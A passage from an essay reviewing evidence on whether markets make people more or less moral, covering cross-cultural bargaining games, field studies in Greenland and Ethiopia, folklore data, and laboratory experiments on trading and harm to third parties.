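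This is a strong objection to calling the offers pure altruism. It matters less for the doux commerce thesis, because a person who behaves well out of habit when nobody is watching is already doing more than Ricard's merchant, who behaves well for fear of scandal. How long the habit lasts once it becomes unprofitable matters more. The economist Ken Binmore, another commentator, noted that when students play a public goods game ten times, with new partners each time, about 90% of them end up contributing nothing. Some may stop because they are tired of subsidising others, not because they have learned to be selfish. Still, people in the two cross-cultural projects played each game once, so their offers show how people behave at first, not how they would behave after being cheated repeatedly.

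### Is cash a market habit?

A stranger who offers cash and asks for a quick decision is more familiar to someone living in Accra than to someone who lives by hunting. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi suggested in his commentary that people who trade have concepts and stories that make the game look like an exchange, so they apply the rules they use for exchanges. People without such experience may be no less fair in general but may not see what the situation calls for.

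The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, recognised the public goods game at once as a *harambee*, the collection their villages hold to build a school or a road. Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. But wealth made no difference to their offers in the ultimatum game, which didn't remind them of anything so specific.

Henrich and colleagues accept most of this and build it into their theory. They say cash and anonymity are useful because they bring out the rules people follow with those they have no lasting relationship with. On that reading, the games measure a particular "market norm" and don't show how kind people are in the rest of their lives. A Machiguenga man who offers an anonymous partner 15% may be very generous to his brother.

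But the familiar rule can't simply be "treat this as business", because reminding Americans of markets made them less generous, even though they live in one of the most commercial societies on earth. When experimenters described the ultimatum game to American students as a seller naming a price to a buyer, the students offered less. In another experiment, players cooperated about a third of the time when the researchers called the game the "Wall Street Game" and about two thirds of the time when they called it the "Community Game". Americans seem to set aside some of what they have learned about sharing with strangers when they think they are bargaining.

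Where the money came from also matters. The players in both projects were dividing a windfall. Vernon Smith cited an American experiment in which the dictators first earned their money. The share who gave nothing rose from 19% to 79%, and to 97% when nobody at all could know what they gave.

People in commercial societies gave more in the dictator game, but this doesn't necessarily refute Montesquieu's claim that a commercial sense of "exact justice" makes people less generous. Neither player had any claim to the windfall, so exact justice may require an equal split. If the dictator earned the money, she is entitled to keep it under exact justice, and nearly all the Americans did. Neither project ran the earned-money version across societies like these, so it is unclear whether the Aché would have kept theirs. So far, the results fit a norm of fair division better than a general increase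 in kindness.

The "stranger" in these games was anonymous but generally came from the same village or area, so players were deciding how much of a day's wage to share with an unknown neighbour. The games didn't test whether markets widen people's sympathy to include the suffering of distant people, although the anthropologist William Jankowiak read the 2005 findings as support for that idea.

### Fifteen is a small number

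Both projects involved thousands of decisions but only fifteen societies each, and the number of societies matters more for a claim about societies. In the 2010 study, the correlation between market integration and average dictator offers was 0.72, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 1.0, so the true relationship could be fairly modest or almost perfect. Two populations from New Guinea gave a lot while buying little. Leaving out one of them, the Au, raised the share of variation explained from 52% to 71%, which is more difference than a single society should make to a law of human behaviour.

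The American evidence in the dictator game consists of fifteen pairs of players from one place in Missouri. It matters which Americans play, because students in rich countries usually give an average of only 20% to 30%, and their most common gift is nothing. The Hadza gave 20% in the first project and the Tsimane 32%, so comparing the Tsimane with American undergraduates would suggest that markets make no difference or make people meaner. Older adults in industrial societies give 40% to 50%, and Henrich and colleagues were right to sample adults at random. But if markets teach a norm of fairness from childhood, students should already give somewhat more than they do.

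Another weakness of the first project was that the researchers didn't all run the games in the same way. Richard Sosis, an anthropologist who runs similar experiments, noticed that offers tended to be higher where players had received a fee for turning up or had spent time together beforehand. He had seen a small change in procedure affect his own results. When he let one group of students eat their pizza before a trust game instead of after it, they trusted each other much more than his other groups did.

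Henrich and colleagues had anticipated Sosis's objection to the early rankings, noting that the same researcher using the same procedure had found large differences, including the gap between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students. The second project gives a better answer because all its researchers followed one protocol, with the same fee, one-to-one instructions and a test of whether players understood the game. In four places that had taken part before, the ultimatum game results were much like the first ones. The objection was reasonable, but it no longer threatens the main finding.

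### What else differs between a camp and a city

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to grow up among the Hadza or in Missouri, as the psychologist Robert Kurzban and the economist Terence Burnham pointed out about the first project. Henrich and colleagues had already conceded that they had "no way of knowing the direction of causality". Societies with busy markets also tend to have bigger settlements and more government. In the first project, the correlation between market integration and political complexity was 0.91, so it is nearly impossible to tell which of them explained the differences in fairness. Bowles attributes civic virtue mainly to courts and other liberal institutions, and the project could not rule this out.

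The second project did better by measuring market integration separately and allowing for schooling, income and community size, but it didn't allow for every difference between societies. Economists often deal with this by comparing people only with others in the same community, which cancels out anything the whole community shares, such as its courts or its history. Henrich and colleagues chose not to do this. They argue that communities share norms too, so the method would cancel out what they wanted to measure.

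They are right about what the method would do. The drawback is that the effect of a shared norm still can't be separated from the effect of everything else a community shares. A town that buys its food probably also has a school, a police post and a road, and its people may have learned to deal fairly with strangers through any of these.

Comparisons within a single society should help test the theory, and in the first project they mostly went against it. People who worked for wages made no higher offers than their neighbours in six of the seven groups where researchers checked, the exception being the Orma. Eric Alden Smith said that Tsimane villages closer to the market town of San Borja had made smaller offers, but the 2005 paper reports no relationship between offers and distance. The Au and Gnau differed in how much they traded but played the same way.

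A defender can fairly reply to the evidence on individuals that a norm spreads through a whole people, including people who never go to market. The theory predicts that even the schoolteacher in a trading town will share the norm. This reply works less well for separate villages, because in the first project Tsimane villages offered different amounts, but the differences did not follow their access to the market. Yamagishi found the gap between individuals and groups puzzling for another reason. If a taste for fairness helps people to trade, those who trade most should have the most to gain from acquiring it.

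Fair-minded people may also seek out markets. People who trust outsiders easily are more likely to take a job in town or sell a crop to a passing dealer, and a village of such people will buy more of its food. Trade would then be correlated with fairness without having caused any of it. The cultural theory partly predicts this, since it holds that fair groups find it easier to trade, but the doux commerce thesis is right only if trade causes at least some of the fairness.

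Henrich and colleagues tried to get around the problem in three of the societies they studied by using distance from market opportunities, which people choose less freely than they choose a job. Distance did not predict people's offers. The psychologist Edmund Fantino and colleagues proposed following people who had moved from villages to cities and testing them in both places. That would still not show whether the city had changed them or they had left because they were already different.

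## Does trade itself cause the difference?

Fair-minded people may seek out markets, and pedlars may seek out fair-minded people, so trade and good morals could go together even if trade had improved nobody. Studying more societies would measure the correlation more precisely, but it wouldn't solve this problem of reverse causation. Researchers need places that got their markets for reasons unconnected with their people's honesty, such as an accident of geography, a decision by an outsider or, better still, random assignment. Economists have looked for all of these, and have also compared people in the same village who earn their living in different ways.

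### Honesty: hunters and wage earners in Greenland

In Greenland, people who live by hunting and fishing and share much of their catch have neighbours who work in shops, schools and fish factories. *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compares these two groups, who have the same local school, police and history.

The researchers had 543 adults in 13 towns and settlements roll a die in private, and paid them 10 kroner (about $1.50) for each point they reported. Honest players would earn 35 kroner on average. Some players were told only these rules. Others learned that any part of the 60-kroner maximum they didn't claim would go to another person taking the survey. The rest learned that it would go to somebody from their own town or settlement, so a player who rolled a two and reported a six took 40 kroner from a neighbour.

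An earlier version of the study, in *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (Agneman, 2020), reports average claims of 39.0 kroner in the first group, 38.7 in the second and 35.1 in the third. On average, then, players cheated outsiders a little and did not cheat their own village.

Most of the cheating came from people who hunted, fished or worked on boats. They claimed about 45 kroner on average when an outsider bore the loss, which is 40% of the way from honest reporting to everybody claiming a six. When a fellow villager bore it, they claimed about 34. People in other jobs claimed about 37 kroner when an outsider bore the loss and 36 when a villager did, which isn't a meaningful difference. Agneman concludes that people in these other jobs didn't cheat anyone, though an average of 37 is also consistent with a little cheating. Sorting people by diet instead of occupation showed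 the same pattern, but with a smaller gap.

Because the rolls were private, these results reflect character. The hunters showed character too, since they gave up easy money rather than take it from a neighbour who would never know. People in market jobs were no more honest than the hunters towards their own village, but they extended the same honesty to more people.

The study's weak point is that people choose their jobs, and someone at ease with strangers may prefer working in a shop to working on a boat. Also, only 39% of those invited took part. When the researchers looked only at people who still lived where they were born, and so had probably had less choice of work, the gap was about as large, although in the comparison by diet it could have been due to chance. They also used the size of a person's birthplace and where the parents were born to predict who would live traditionally.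 Those estimates pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Growing up in a tiny settlement may itself make people loyal to it, whatever job they take later. The study rules out differences between villages much better than it rules out self-selection.

### Cooperation and trust: cattle markets in Ethiopia

The locations of markets in one part of Ethiopia came closer to the accident that researchers need. In the late 1880s Menelik, then king of Shoa and later emperor of Ethiopia, began conquering the homeland of the Arsi Oromo, herders who had no towns or trading centres. He built military camps there on easily defended high ground. The soldiers and their families needed supplies, and after Menelik died in 1913 the camps became market places. Herding settlements older than the camps were now between one and five hours' walk from a market.

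*Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024) compares people from the same clan who attend the same market but live at different distances from it. Rustagi had 720 of them play a public goods game in anonymous pairs. Each player had six birr and stated how much to put into the common pot for each amount the partner might contribute. A free rider always puts in nothing, while a "conditional cooperator" puts in more when the partner does.

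Rustagi scored each player by the correlation between the two contributions. The average score was 0.5, and it fell by 0.18 for every additional 1.1 hours of walking to a market. People farther from a market also expected their partners to contribute about 0.65 birr less, compared with an average guess of 2.7 birr. These guesses are the closest the study comes to measuring trust. In real life, people farther from a market spent six fewer hours a month patrolling their settlement's common forest, compared with an average of 28 hours.

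To find out why, Rustagi asked groups of herders about a man who knowingly sells a sick cow. Far from the markets, people mostly sold animals to neighbours they would meet again at weddings and funerals, so a cheat would soon lose his reputation. Near the markets, herders dealt with strangers among thousands of other traders, and some laughed at the idea that a buyer might find the seller again and get his money back. Rustagi thinks that where neither the police nor reputation can protect buyers, trade depends on a norm of fair dealing, and that people who live by such trade acquire that norm.

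He tested this with other markets, which mainly sold goods that buyers can check for themselves. People who lived near these markets were also more prosperous, but no more cooperative. The cattle markets, which set aside a second day for goods such as rubber boots, candles and honey, gave a similar result. People who came often on the livestock day were more cooperative, but coming often on the second day made no such difference.

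If this is right, buying and selling does little for morals unless it gives people a chance to cheat. Perfect competition would also do little, because it leaves nobody any need to be honest. The finding fits Smith less well, because he expected honesty from dealers whose customers would hear about a trick, but in Ethiopia the norm was strongest where an individual seller could most easily disappear.

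Reputation still matters in these markets, however. Oromo people customarily announce their clan when they meet, so a buyer who can't find a seller who cheated him can still punish the seller's clan. People cooperated in the anonymous game, where no such punishment was possible, but we can't tell from the game how long they would keep cooperating if clans stopped mattering.

There are other reasons for caution. Elders reported almost no movement of households between settlements over six decades, but the markets are much older than that, so cooperative families could have moved closer before then. Forests near a market may need more patrols because they attract more intruders. Rustagi also asked herders whether market exchange "teaches you not to cheat", which is a leading question. Still, the idea that honest people attract trade doesn't explain well why markets grew from army camps, or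 why trading cattle should matter more than trading candles.

### Universalism: the evidence from folklore

Researchers can compare many more societies by studying their folklore. Enke (2023), in *Market exposure and human morality*, used a catalogue of 2,564 story motifs that the folklorist Yuri Berezkin assembled from peoples around the world. For 943 groups, Enke measured how many of 30 concepts connected with trade or money, such as "market" and "profit", appeared in their folklore. He did the same for concepts connected with trust, helping others and moral emotions. To measure universalism, he compared concepts such as "justice" and "tolerance" with concepts such as "family" and "obedience".

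Groups with more commerce in their stories had more of all four. A group one standard deviation higher on the market index (roughly the gap between an average group and one in the top sixth) was 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism, 0.41 on trust and 0.29 on helping. The pattern also held in comparisons of neighbouring groups less than 100 kilometres apart.

Enke accepts that morals may also have shaped markets. To isolate the effect of markets, he used instrumental variables, which are factors that make trade more likely but have no other connection with people's morals. His instruments were how close a group lived to ancient trade routes and how ecologically diverse its homeland was. Diversity encourages trade because herders have more to exchange with forest people than with other herders. Enke used geography alone to predict how commercial each group would have been, then checked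 whether the groups with higher predictions had more universalist stories. Because a group's morals can't change its geography, reverse causation can't produce the result if the instruments are sound.

The predicted groups did have more universalist stories, but there are several ways the argument could fail:

- Groups with a certain outlook may have chosen to settle near trade routes that already existed, as Enke acknowledges.
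- Trade routes carry more than goods. Enke's measure of the routes follows earlier research on how Islam spread along them, so a people near a route may have learned about justice from a preacher and not from a merchant. His measure of ecological diversity comes from research on trade and the growth of African states, which suggests that rulers and courts might also be responsible. Against this, he finds that groups whose stories mention political and legal institutions more often are less universalist.
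- The two instruments give similar answers, but this is reassuring only if at least one of them is sound. If both affected morals through religion, they could agree and both be wrong.

The effect on universalism is also three or four times as large when estimated with the instruments, which is slightly worrying. Noisy data can cause such an increase, but so can a hidden effect of geography on morals that doesn't come through trade. The effect on trust is no longer distinguishable from zero when Enke uses the instruments to compare only groups within the same modern country.

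The stories are indirect evidence of how people behaved. The method ignores context, so it counts a tale about a trusting farmer who loses his cow to a swindler as a tale about trust. At best, folklore shows which ideals adults passed on to children. Guilt and shame did appear more often in the folklore of commercial societies, and guilt is a sign of an internalised norm, but nobody can now check whether the people who told these stories traded honestly.

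### What neighbours lose

*Moral Boundaries* (2023), Enke's review of the field, defines universalism by how people divide a given "moral budget" among others, not by how kind they are overall. Suppose two people each have $100 to divide between a friend and a stranger. A universalist gives $50 to each, while someone who puts friends first might give the friend $80 and the stranger $20. Both give away the same total, but the universalist gives $30 more of it to the stranger.

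*Reconnecting Morality with Political Economy* (Enke, 2025) reports that more universalist American districts donate more to distant places but less to local causes. A group's score on Enke's folklore index also rises if its stories mention fairness more often or family less often.

There is some evidence that markets loosen local ties. In research that Enke summarises, Banerjee and colleagues compared Indian villages with and without access to formal credit, and found that social ties weakened in the villages that gained access. People had apparently kept up some friendships partly because they might need a loan from those friends. This fits Montesquieu's view that commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way.

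The results from Greenland look different. People in market jobs were more honest with outsiders than the hunters were, and about as honest with their own village. This may be because being honest with one person doesn't stop someone being honest with another. A shopkeeper who gives a tourist the right change can be just as honest with her cousin, but she can't give her cousin the evening or the $50 that she has already given to a stranger. Trade could therefore make people more honest with strangers without taking anything from their neighbours, while extending sympathy to strangers takes time and money away from neighbours.

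### Peace: ports, moneylenders and shares

South Asia offers a long-run test of Montesquieu's claim that mutual need leads to peace. Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, studied towns that had been medieval trading ports. Muslims there had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus could not easily copy, so each group needed the other. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, although their populations were more mixed. The original incentive was long gone, because Europeans had broken the Muslim hold on overseas trade two centuries earlier.

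Local organisations, rather than a change in people's character, may explain why peace outlasted the incentive for it. According to a summary of the research by Stanford's business school, organisations that grew out of trade between the groups were especially good at reducing violence when politicians had most to gain from it. Such organisations can stop a riot even among people who still dislike each other. Reverse causation isn't fully ruled out either, because tolerant towns may have attracted more Muslim merchants.

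Trade between groups that compete can have the opposite effect. In medieval Germany, the Catholic ban on usury gave Jews a near-monopoly on moneylending. After the Reformation of 1517, Protestants could also lend money. Becker and Pascali found that persecution and anti-Jewish publications then became more common in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones. Montesquieu had noticed the same weakness in his argument when he described England's jealousy of other trading nations.

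Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo came closest to assigning trade at random, by giving randomly chosen Israelis money to trade in the stock market. According to Enke, these people developed more left-wing views and values he would call universalist. Rustagi mentions a 2025 paper by Jha, Shayo and Weiss that finds a short-term effect on trust. Random selection makes the direction of cause clear, which is a large advantage over the other studies. But people who buy shares don't have to deal with customers, and they may want peace because war would lower the value of their shares. The experiment is therefore better evidence that owning assets changes political opinions than that dealing with people makes anyone more honest.

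### Generosity: a tournament for typists

Chen and Reinhart also used random assignment in *Markets and morality*. In May 2009 they hired 180 online workers, mostly from the United States and India, to copy out paragraphs from a machine translation of *The Wealth of Nations* into Tagalog, a language of the Philippines. Half earned 10 cents a paragraph. The others competed in groups of three, in which the most accurate typist earned 30 cents a paragraph and the other two earned nothing. Everyone then answered a question about a runaway trolley and decided whether to give 10 cents to the Red Cross or Red Crescent.

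In one version of the question, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Among workers on the fixed rate, 47% thought this morally permissible, compared with 13% of those in the tournament. When the choice was to turn the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, 83% of each group approved.

Chen and Reinhart read the first result as a stronger commitment to moral rules, and report that the effect reverses in richer countries. In their basic linear estimates, though, the effect only shrinks as income rises. Across both versions of the question, competition lowered approval by about 32 percentage points at India's income level and by about four at America's. The effect would reverse only above roughly $70,000 per person, more than any country in the sample earned at the time. Most of the workers were American or Indian, so this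 is close to a comparison of two countries that differ in much more than income.

Their explanation is that competition feels unfamiliar or unfair where markets are less developed, and that people in a bad mood are less willing to sacrifice one person to save five. Where competition is normal, it may instead make people think about efficiency. This is plausible, but it would mean that the Indian workers refused to push the man because the tournament had put them in a bad mood, which is not what Montesquieu meant by gentle manners. The experiment also lasted only about half an hour, and both groups were doing paid work. It therefore compares two kinds of pay and can't show what trade does to people who had none before.

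The donations are the only direct test of generosity in any of these randomised experiments, and they don't support the doux commerce thesis. In the tournament, 41% of workers donated, compared with 51% on the fixed rate, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Within the tournament, 54% of winners donated and 32% of losers did, and Chen and Reinhart suggest that competition made productive workers more generous. But workers decided whether to donate before they knew who had won, so winning can't have made them more generous. At most, accurate typists were more generous because they expected to win.

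## Do markets weaken morals when someone else pays the price?

People harmed by a trade they took no part in, like Montesquieu's Polish peasants, depend more than customers do on the trader's own scruples. According to the self-destruction thesis, trading erodes those scruples. Economists have tested a narrow version of this claim in the laboratory by checking whether people accept more harm to a third party when they trade than when they decide alone.

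### Ten euros or a mouse

The best-known test is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. In 2012 they ran an experiment in Bonn with 787 people, who could earn money by letting a laboratory mouse die. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would have killed them all without the experiment. Participants watched a video of mice suffocating slowly in gas. If someone chose to save a mouse, the researchers bought it and looked after it.

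Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, and 45.9% took the money. Others traded in markets. In the simplest, a seller and a buyer had €20 to divide. If they agreed on a price, the seller received it, the buyer kept the rest and the mouse died. If they didn't agree, neither earned anything and the mouse lived. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of these sellers were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. The share was 75.9% in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, according to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*. When Falk and Szech replaced the mice with coupons, trading made much less difference.

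Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. BioEdge quotes Szech as saying that traders think about competition and profit, share the guilt with a partner and see other people ignoring the norm. In a large market, traders can also tell themselves that somebody else will make the deal if they don't.

Prices in Falk and Szech's larger market fell from round to round, which they saw as a further sign of moral decay. This is weak evidence because sellers outnumbered buyers, which tends to push prices down whatever people are selling, as Sutter, Huber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Where to look for the morals in markets?* In their experiment, 640 students traded in markets where each pair could divide €21.40. In half of the markets, every trade cancelled a donation of that amount for measles vaccine. Traders made fewer deals in those markets, but prices depended mostly on whether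 buyers or sellers were in the majority. The number of trades is therefore a better guide to people's scruples than the price.

### Was it the market?

Breyer and Weimann (2014) argue in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that people behaved better in the version of the experiment that resembled a real market. Most shoppers don't haggle. Someone choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate sees two prices and picks one, much like someone deciding alone whether to give up €10 to save a mouse. That is a fair point about supermarkets, but plenty of commerce does involve bargaining, especially between firms. And deciding which version to call a market doesn't explain why people behaved differently in the two.

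Breyer and Weimann also counted the dead mice. When people decided alone, 45.9% died, hardly different from the 47.7% in the two-person market. Falk and Szech argued that a trade needs two willing people, so if bargaining had left everyone's morals unchanged, only about 21% of the mice (45.9% of 45.9%) should have died. Breyer and Weimann rejected this calculation, because a person who wants €14 can still trade with one who would accept €6.

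They are right about that, but the count doesn't settle the question in their favour either. Two people can agree on a split of €20 only if at least one of them would accept €10 or less, which is true of about 71% of random pairs. If morals were unchanged, the death rate could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 71%, depending on how much money the more reluctant people wanted.

Their most useful objection is that Falk and Szech changed several things at once. The traders bargained over the price instead of responding to a fixed one, and two people shared the decision. The traders also played ten rounds, only one of which counted for payment, while the people who decided alone chose once.

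### One round or ten

In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of the market from the effect of repetition. They replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India who needed an operation costing about 60 Swiss francs. Participants in Zurich could let the researchers pay for the operation, or cancel the payment and take up to 20 francs for themselves. The researchers also asked 62 other people how their group would judge taking the money, and 61 expected most of the group to call it inappropriate.

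In the market version, two people had three minutes to agree on how to divide the 20 francs, and any agreement cancelled the operation. In the other version, one person decided alone which splits to accept, and a passive second person received the remainder. Both versions had the same money at stake and the same number of people who could gain. Some participants played one round and others played ten, and those in the market were randomly paired again for each round. The table shows how many were willing to cancel the operation for 10 francs or less.

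| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Bartling and colleagues reproduced the original finding. Ten rounds of bargaining raised the share by 33 points compared with a single decision made alone, but most of the increase came from repetition. The market itself added less than one point in a single round and about five points over ten rounds, and either gap could easily be due to chance. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a market effect of ten points, though probably not one as large as Falk and Szech reported.

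On average, participants were about as willing to take the money in the last round as in the first, so the results don't show that repetition corrupts people. The ten-round figures include anyone who accepted 10 francs or less even once. Someone with a one-in-five chance of accepting in each round has an 89% chance of accepting at least once in ten rounds, even if they never become more willing to accept.

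Of the people who decided alone ten times, about 60% changed their minimum price at some point. Based on each person's lowest price, 89.5% of the whole group would cancel the operation for 10 francs or less. Based on the highest, only 42.1% would, almost the same share as among people who decided once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a good deed in one round may make people feel entitled to a worse one in another. Based on each person's median price, the share is about 57% with or without a market, so some of the decline remains.

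### If I don't, someone else will

In these experiments nobody could make more than one trade per round, so refusing a trade often prevented some harm. In many real markets, someone else can make the trade instead. A passenger who gives up a cheap flight for the sake of the climate, for example, may leave the seat to another passenger. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) tested what happens when traders can replace each other in this way.

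Each of their markets had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccine. The first trades were very profitable, but profits shrank, and in the last fifth of the possible trades the buyer and seller had only 20 cents per trade to share. In a practice round with no donations at stake, every group made every possible trade.

| Limit for each trader | Possible trades in the market | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
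|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 | 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit | 15 | 99% | 83% |

Raising the limit from one trade to three barely changed the share of trades made, but removing the limit changed it a lot, because others could then make any trade that someone refused. The last three trades in the unlimited market cost UNICEF €4.50 and earned the traders 60 cents between them. When the same people decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents.

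One possible explanation is that a few unscrupulous traders caused most of the harm. Without a limit, one buyer and one seller who care nothing about vaccines can make all 15 trades even if everyone else refuses to trade, whereas a limit of three would hold that pair to three. The total harm in an unlimited market could therefore depend on the two least scrupulous traders and very little on the average person's morals.

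The other explanation is the replacement excuse, the thought that refusing is pointless because somebody else will make the trade anyway. Even people who care a good deal about the harm can use this excuse.

Ziegler and colleagues found that the excuse mattered much more. When they formed groups entirely of people with moderate scruples and told them so, the groups made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unlimited markets, 72% of the more scrupulous half of traders tried to make the 20-cent deals, compared with 94% of the other half. A ruthless minority could still do all the damage in a market where most people refused to trade, but that was not the case here.

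Ziegler and colleagues also changed what people expected of each other. Before one of the late trades, they told some groups about an earlier session in which most traders had tried to make that trade, and others about a session in which nobody had. Hearing that nobody had tried lowered the share of first movers who tried to trade by about 26 percentage points. So the excuse that others will trade anyway can be self-fulfilling, since people trade because they expect others to.

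On average, participants in all three kinds of market considered it somewhat inappropriate to cancel a donation, with little difference between the markets. They were breaking a norm that they recognised. One of them wrote afterwards that "my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow". There was also a small sign that trading had changed people's character. When people decided alone again after trading in either of the larger markets, they asked for about 20 cents less to cancel a €1.50 donation than they had before. The drop was smaller among people who had traded single units or hadn't traded at all. But the second decision came on the same day as the first, so any change may not have lasted.

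Ziegler and colleagues disagree with Bartling's group about markets where each person can make only one trade. In the first round, 62% of traders cancelled a donation for €1.50 or less, compared with 49% of people deciding alone. Over four rounds, 89% of traders did so at least once, compared with 59% of people deciding alone. Repetition can't explain these gaps, because both groups had the same number of rounds.

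A difference in the comparison groups might explain why the gap between traders and people deciding alone disappeared in Zurich. Ziegler and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper (2022) that people deciding alone in Amsterdam weighed only their own money against the donation. A trader who refuses a deal takes money away from her partner as well as herself, so some of the extra trading in Amsterdam may have come from consideration for the partner, at the expense of the children who needed vaccine. In Zurich, people deciding alone also had a partner who stood to gain. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

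People don't always use the replacement excuse. Ziegler and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir in which participants didn't use it if a social norm clearly condemned the selfish choice. *Social Norms and Market Behavior* (Riehm, Fugger and colleagues, 2021) also found more restraint in very large markets, each with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers from the general German population. Each trade gave the two traders €18 to divide and cancelled 50 doses of measles vaccine. Most people refused to enter the market.

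Many of those who could base their decision on what others did chose to do so. In another version, most observers spent some of their own money to punish a trader. These people played only once and could trade only one coupon, so they faced less temptation than the Amsterdam students. But the results suggest that imitation can spread restraint as well as selfishness.

### Calling it a sale

The word "sale" alone may change how people behave. In *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) asked 453 people in Toulouse to make choices that resembled selling a "lemon", American slang for a defective car. In one choice, the selfish option raised a participant's payment from 150 points to 165 and cut another person's from 100 to 90. In some of the harsher choices, participants could gain five points by reducing the other person's payment by 160.

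Under the neutral wording, the options were X and Y. Under the market wording, the same options were "Sell" and "Not Sell", the players were a seller and a buyer, and the instructions explained that the good had a defect. People made 9.03 selfish choices out of 20 with the market wording and 7.08 with the neutral one. The market instructions also stated that the buyer would be better off without the sale, so people can't have misunderstood the harm. Perhaps they felt that buyers should look after themselves in a sale.

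The market wording raised the share of selfish choices by 14 percentage points, but by much less when the instructions reminded people that they were equally likely to end up as the buyer. With the reminder, the increase was three points when each person saw only one wording, which could be chance, and seven points when the same people saw both. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe think the reminder leads people to ask how they would fare if everyone acted as they do. If so, a dealer who buys as often as he sells might be more considerate than one who only sells.

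The victim here was the buyer, so the result counts against even the modest claim that trade makes people honest with their trading partners. But the buyer was anonymous, couldn't refuse the goods or complain, and never dealt with the seller again. Smith would have expected sellers to behave badly under those conditions.

### One question, 45 experiments

Each of these findings depends on the details of one experiment, and those details matter more than researchers usually admit. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each.

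On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect this small, a random person from the competitive groups would behave worse than a random person from the other groups about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect.

Results varied widely across the designs. Seven produced at least suggestive evidence that competition makes people behave worse, two produced evidence that it makes them behave better, and 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues calculate that a researcher picking one design at random could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31. Larger samples would narrow that range only a little, because the true effect seems to vary across designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten.

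The teams measured different behaviours, with 23 designs testing cheating, nine testing generosity to other players and nine testing donations to charity. One team paid people 10 pence for each puzzle they said they had solved, and in the competitive version added 70 pence for beating a rival. Lying could earn people more in that version, so extra lying might reflect the larger reward rather than weaker morals. In 26 of the designs, bad behaviour improved a player's chances of winning. Yet that feature, together with the type of behaviour and the use of cash prizes, explained only about 6% of the differences in results between designs.

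Competition also differs from trade, because someone loses a contest, whereas a sale needs both sides to agree. We therefore can't use the 45 designs to decide between Bartling's group and Ziegler's, but they make the disagreement less surprising, since they show that two careful experiments on the same broad question can easily give different answers.

### Partners and outsiders

The field evidence looked more favourable to markets. In Ethiopia, people who lived near cattle markets cooperated more, and in Greenland, people with market jobs were honest even when an outsider bore the loss. But these studies measured how people who had lived with markets for years behaved when they weren't trading. The Greenlanders rolled their dice alone, and nobody else could take the money if they left it.

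The laboratory experiments measure what people do during a trade, and the same person can behave well in one setting and badly in another. Ziegler's participants initially valued a €1.50 donation at €1.42 on average when they decided alone, then gave such donations up for a few cents in the unlimited market. A society might therefore teach its members to care about strangers, as the folklore evidence suggests, and still give them markets in which caring seems pointless. Hirschman thought commerce both builds up and wears down morals, and wanted to know when one effect is stronger. Commerce may damage morals most where a trader can't prevent a harmful deal by refusing it.

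The other important difference is who gets hurt. More business between a buyer and a seller gives each more reason to be honest with the other, but no more reason to protect the leprosy patient. The ten rounds in Zurich didn't even test how repeat business affects the partners themselves, because each market trader met a new random partner every round.

Repeat business could make things worse for outsiders. Suppose a wholesaler refuses to sell a customer a pesticide that would poison his neighbour's well. If he is a stranger passing through, she loses the profit on one order. If he orders once a year and responds by taking all his business elsewhere, she also loses future profits worth about 20 times as much, at an interest rate of 5%. Those future profits give her a strong reason to be honest with him, but they also make it far more expensive for her to protect his neighbour.

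## How much of the trust between firms rests on people?

Adam Smith's dealer owned his business, so if he cheated, he risked his own name and money. In a large company, a salesman makes the promise, factory workers keep or break it, and shareholders own the name. Economists have shown that such a firm could be trustworthy even if nobody in it cared about honesty. But businesspeople talked a great deal about particular people when sociologists and lawyers asked how they dealt with other firms.

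### A name that outlives its owners

An owner who is about to retire has little reason to stay honest for the sake of her reputation. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, avoids this problem by separating the firm's name from the people who run it. An owner buys the name when she starts and can sell it when she leaves, but only if she hasn't abused it.

Suppose each owner keeps a firm for one year and makes a profit of π. She could make an extra *g* by cheating her customers, but they would find out before she left, and the firm's name would become worthless. If she is honest, she can sell the name for *V* when she leaves. The next owner will pay up to a year's profit plus δ*V*, the value today of reselling the name a year later, so *V* = π + δ*V*, or *V* = π ÷ (1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays as long as *g* is no more than δ*V*. The same condition applies to a trader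 who stays in business forever and whose customers always catch cheating.

At 5% interest, a firm that makes $100,000 a year has a name worth $2.1 million. If an owner who is leaving cheats, she gives up the chance of selling that name, which is worth $2 million to her today. She has this much to lose even if she doesn't care about her customers.

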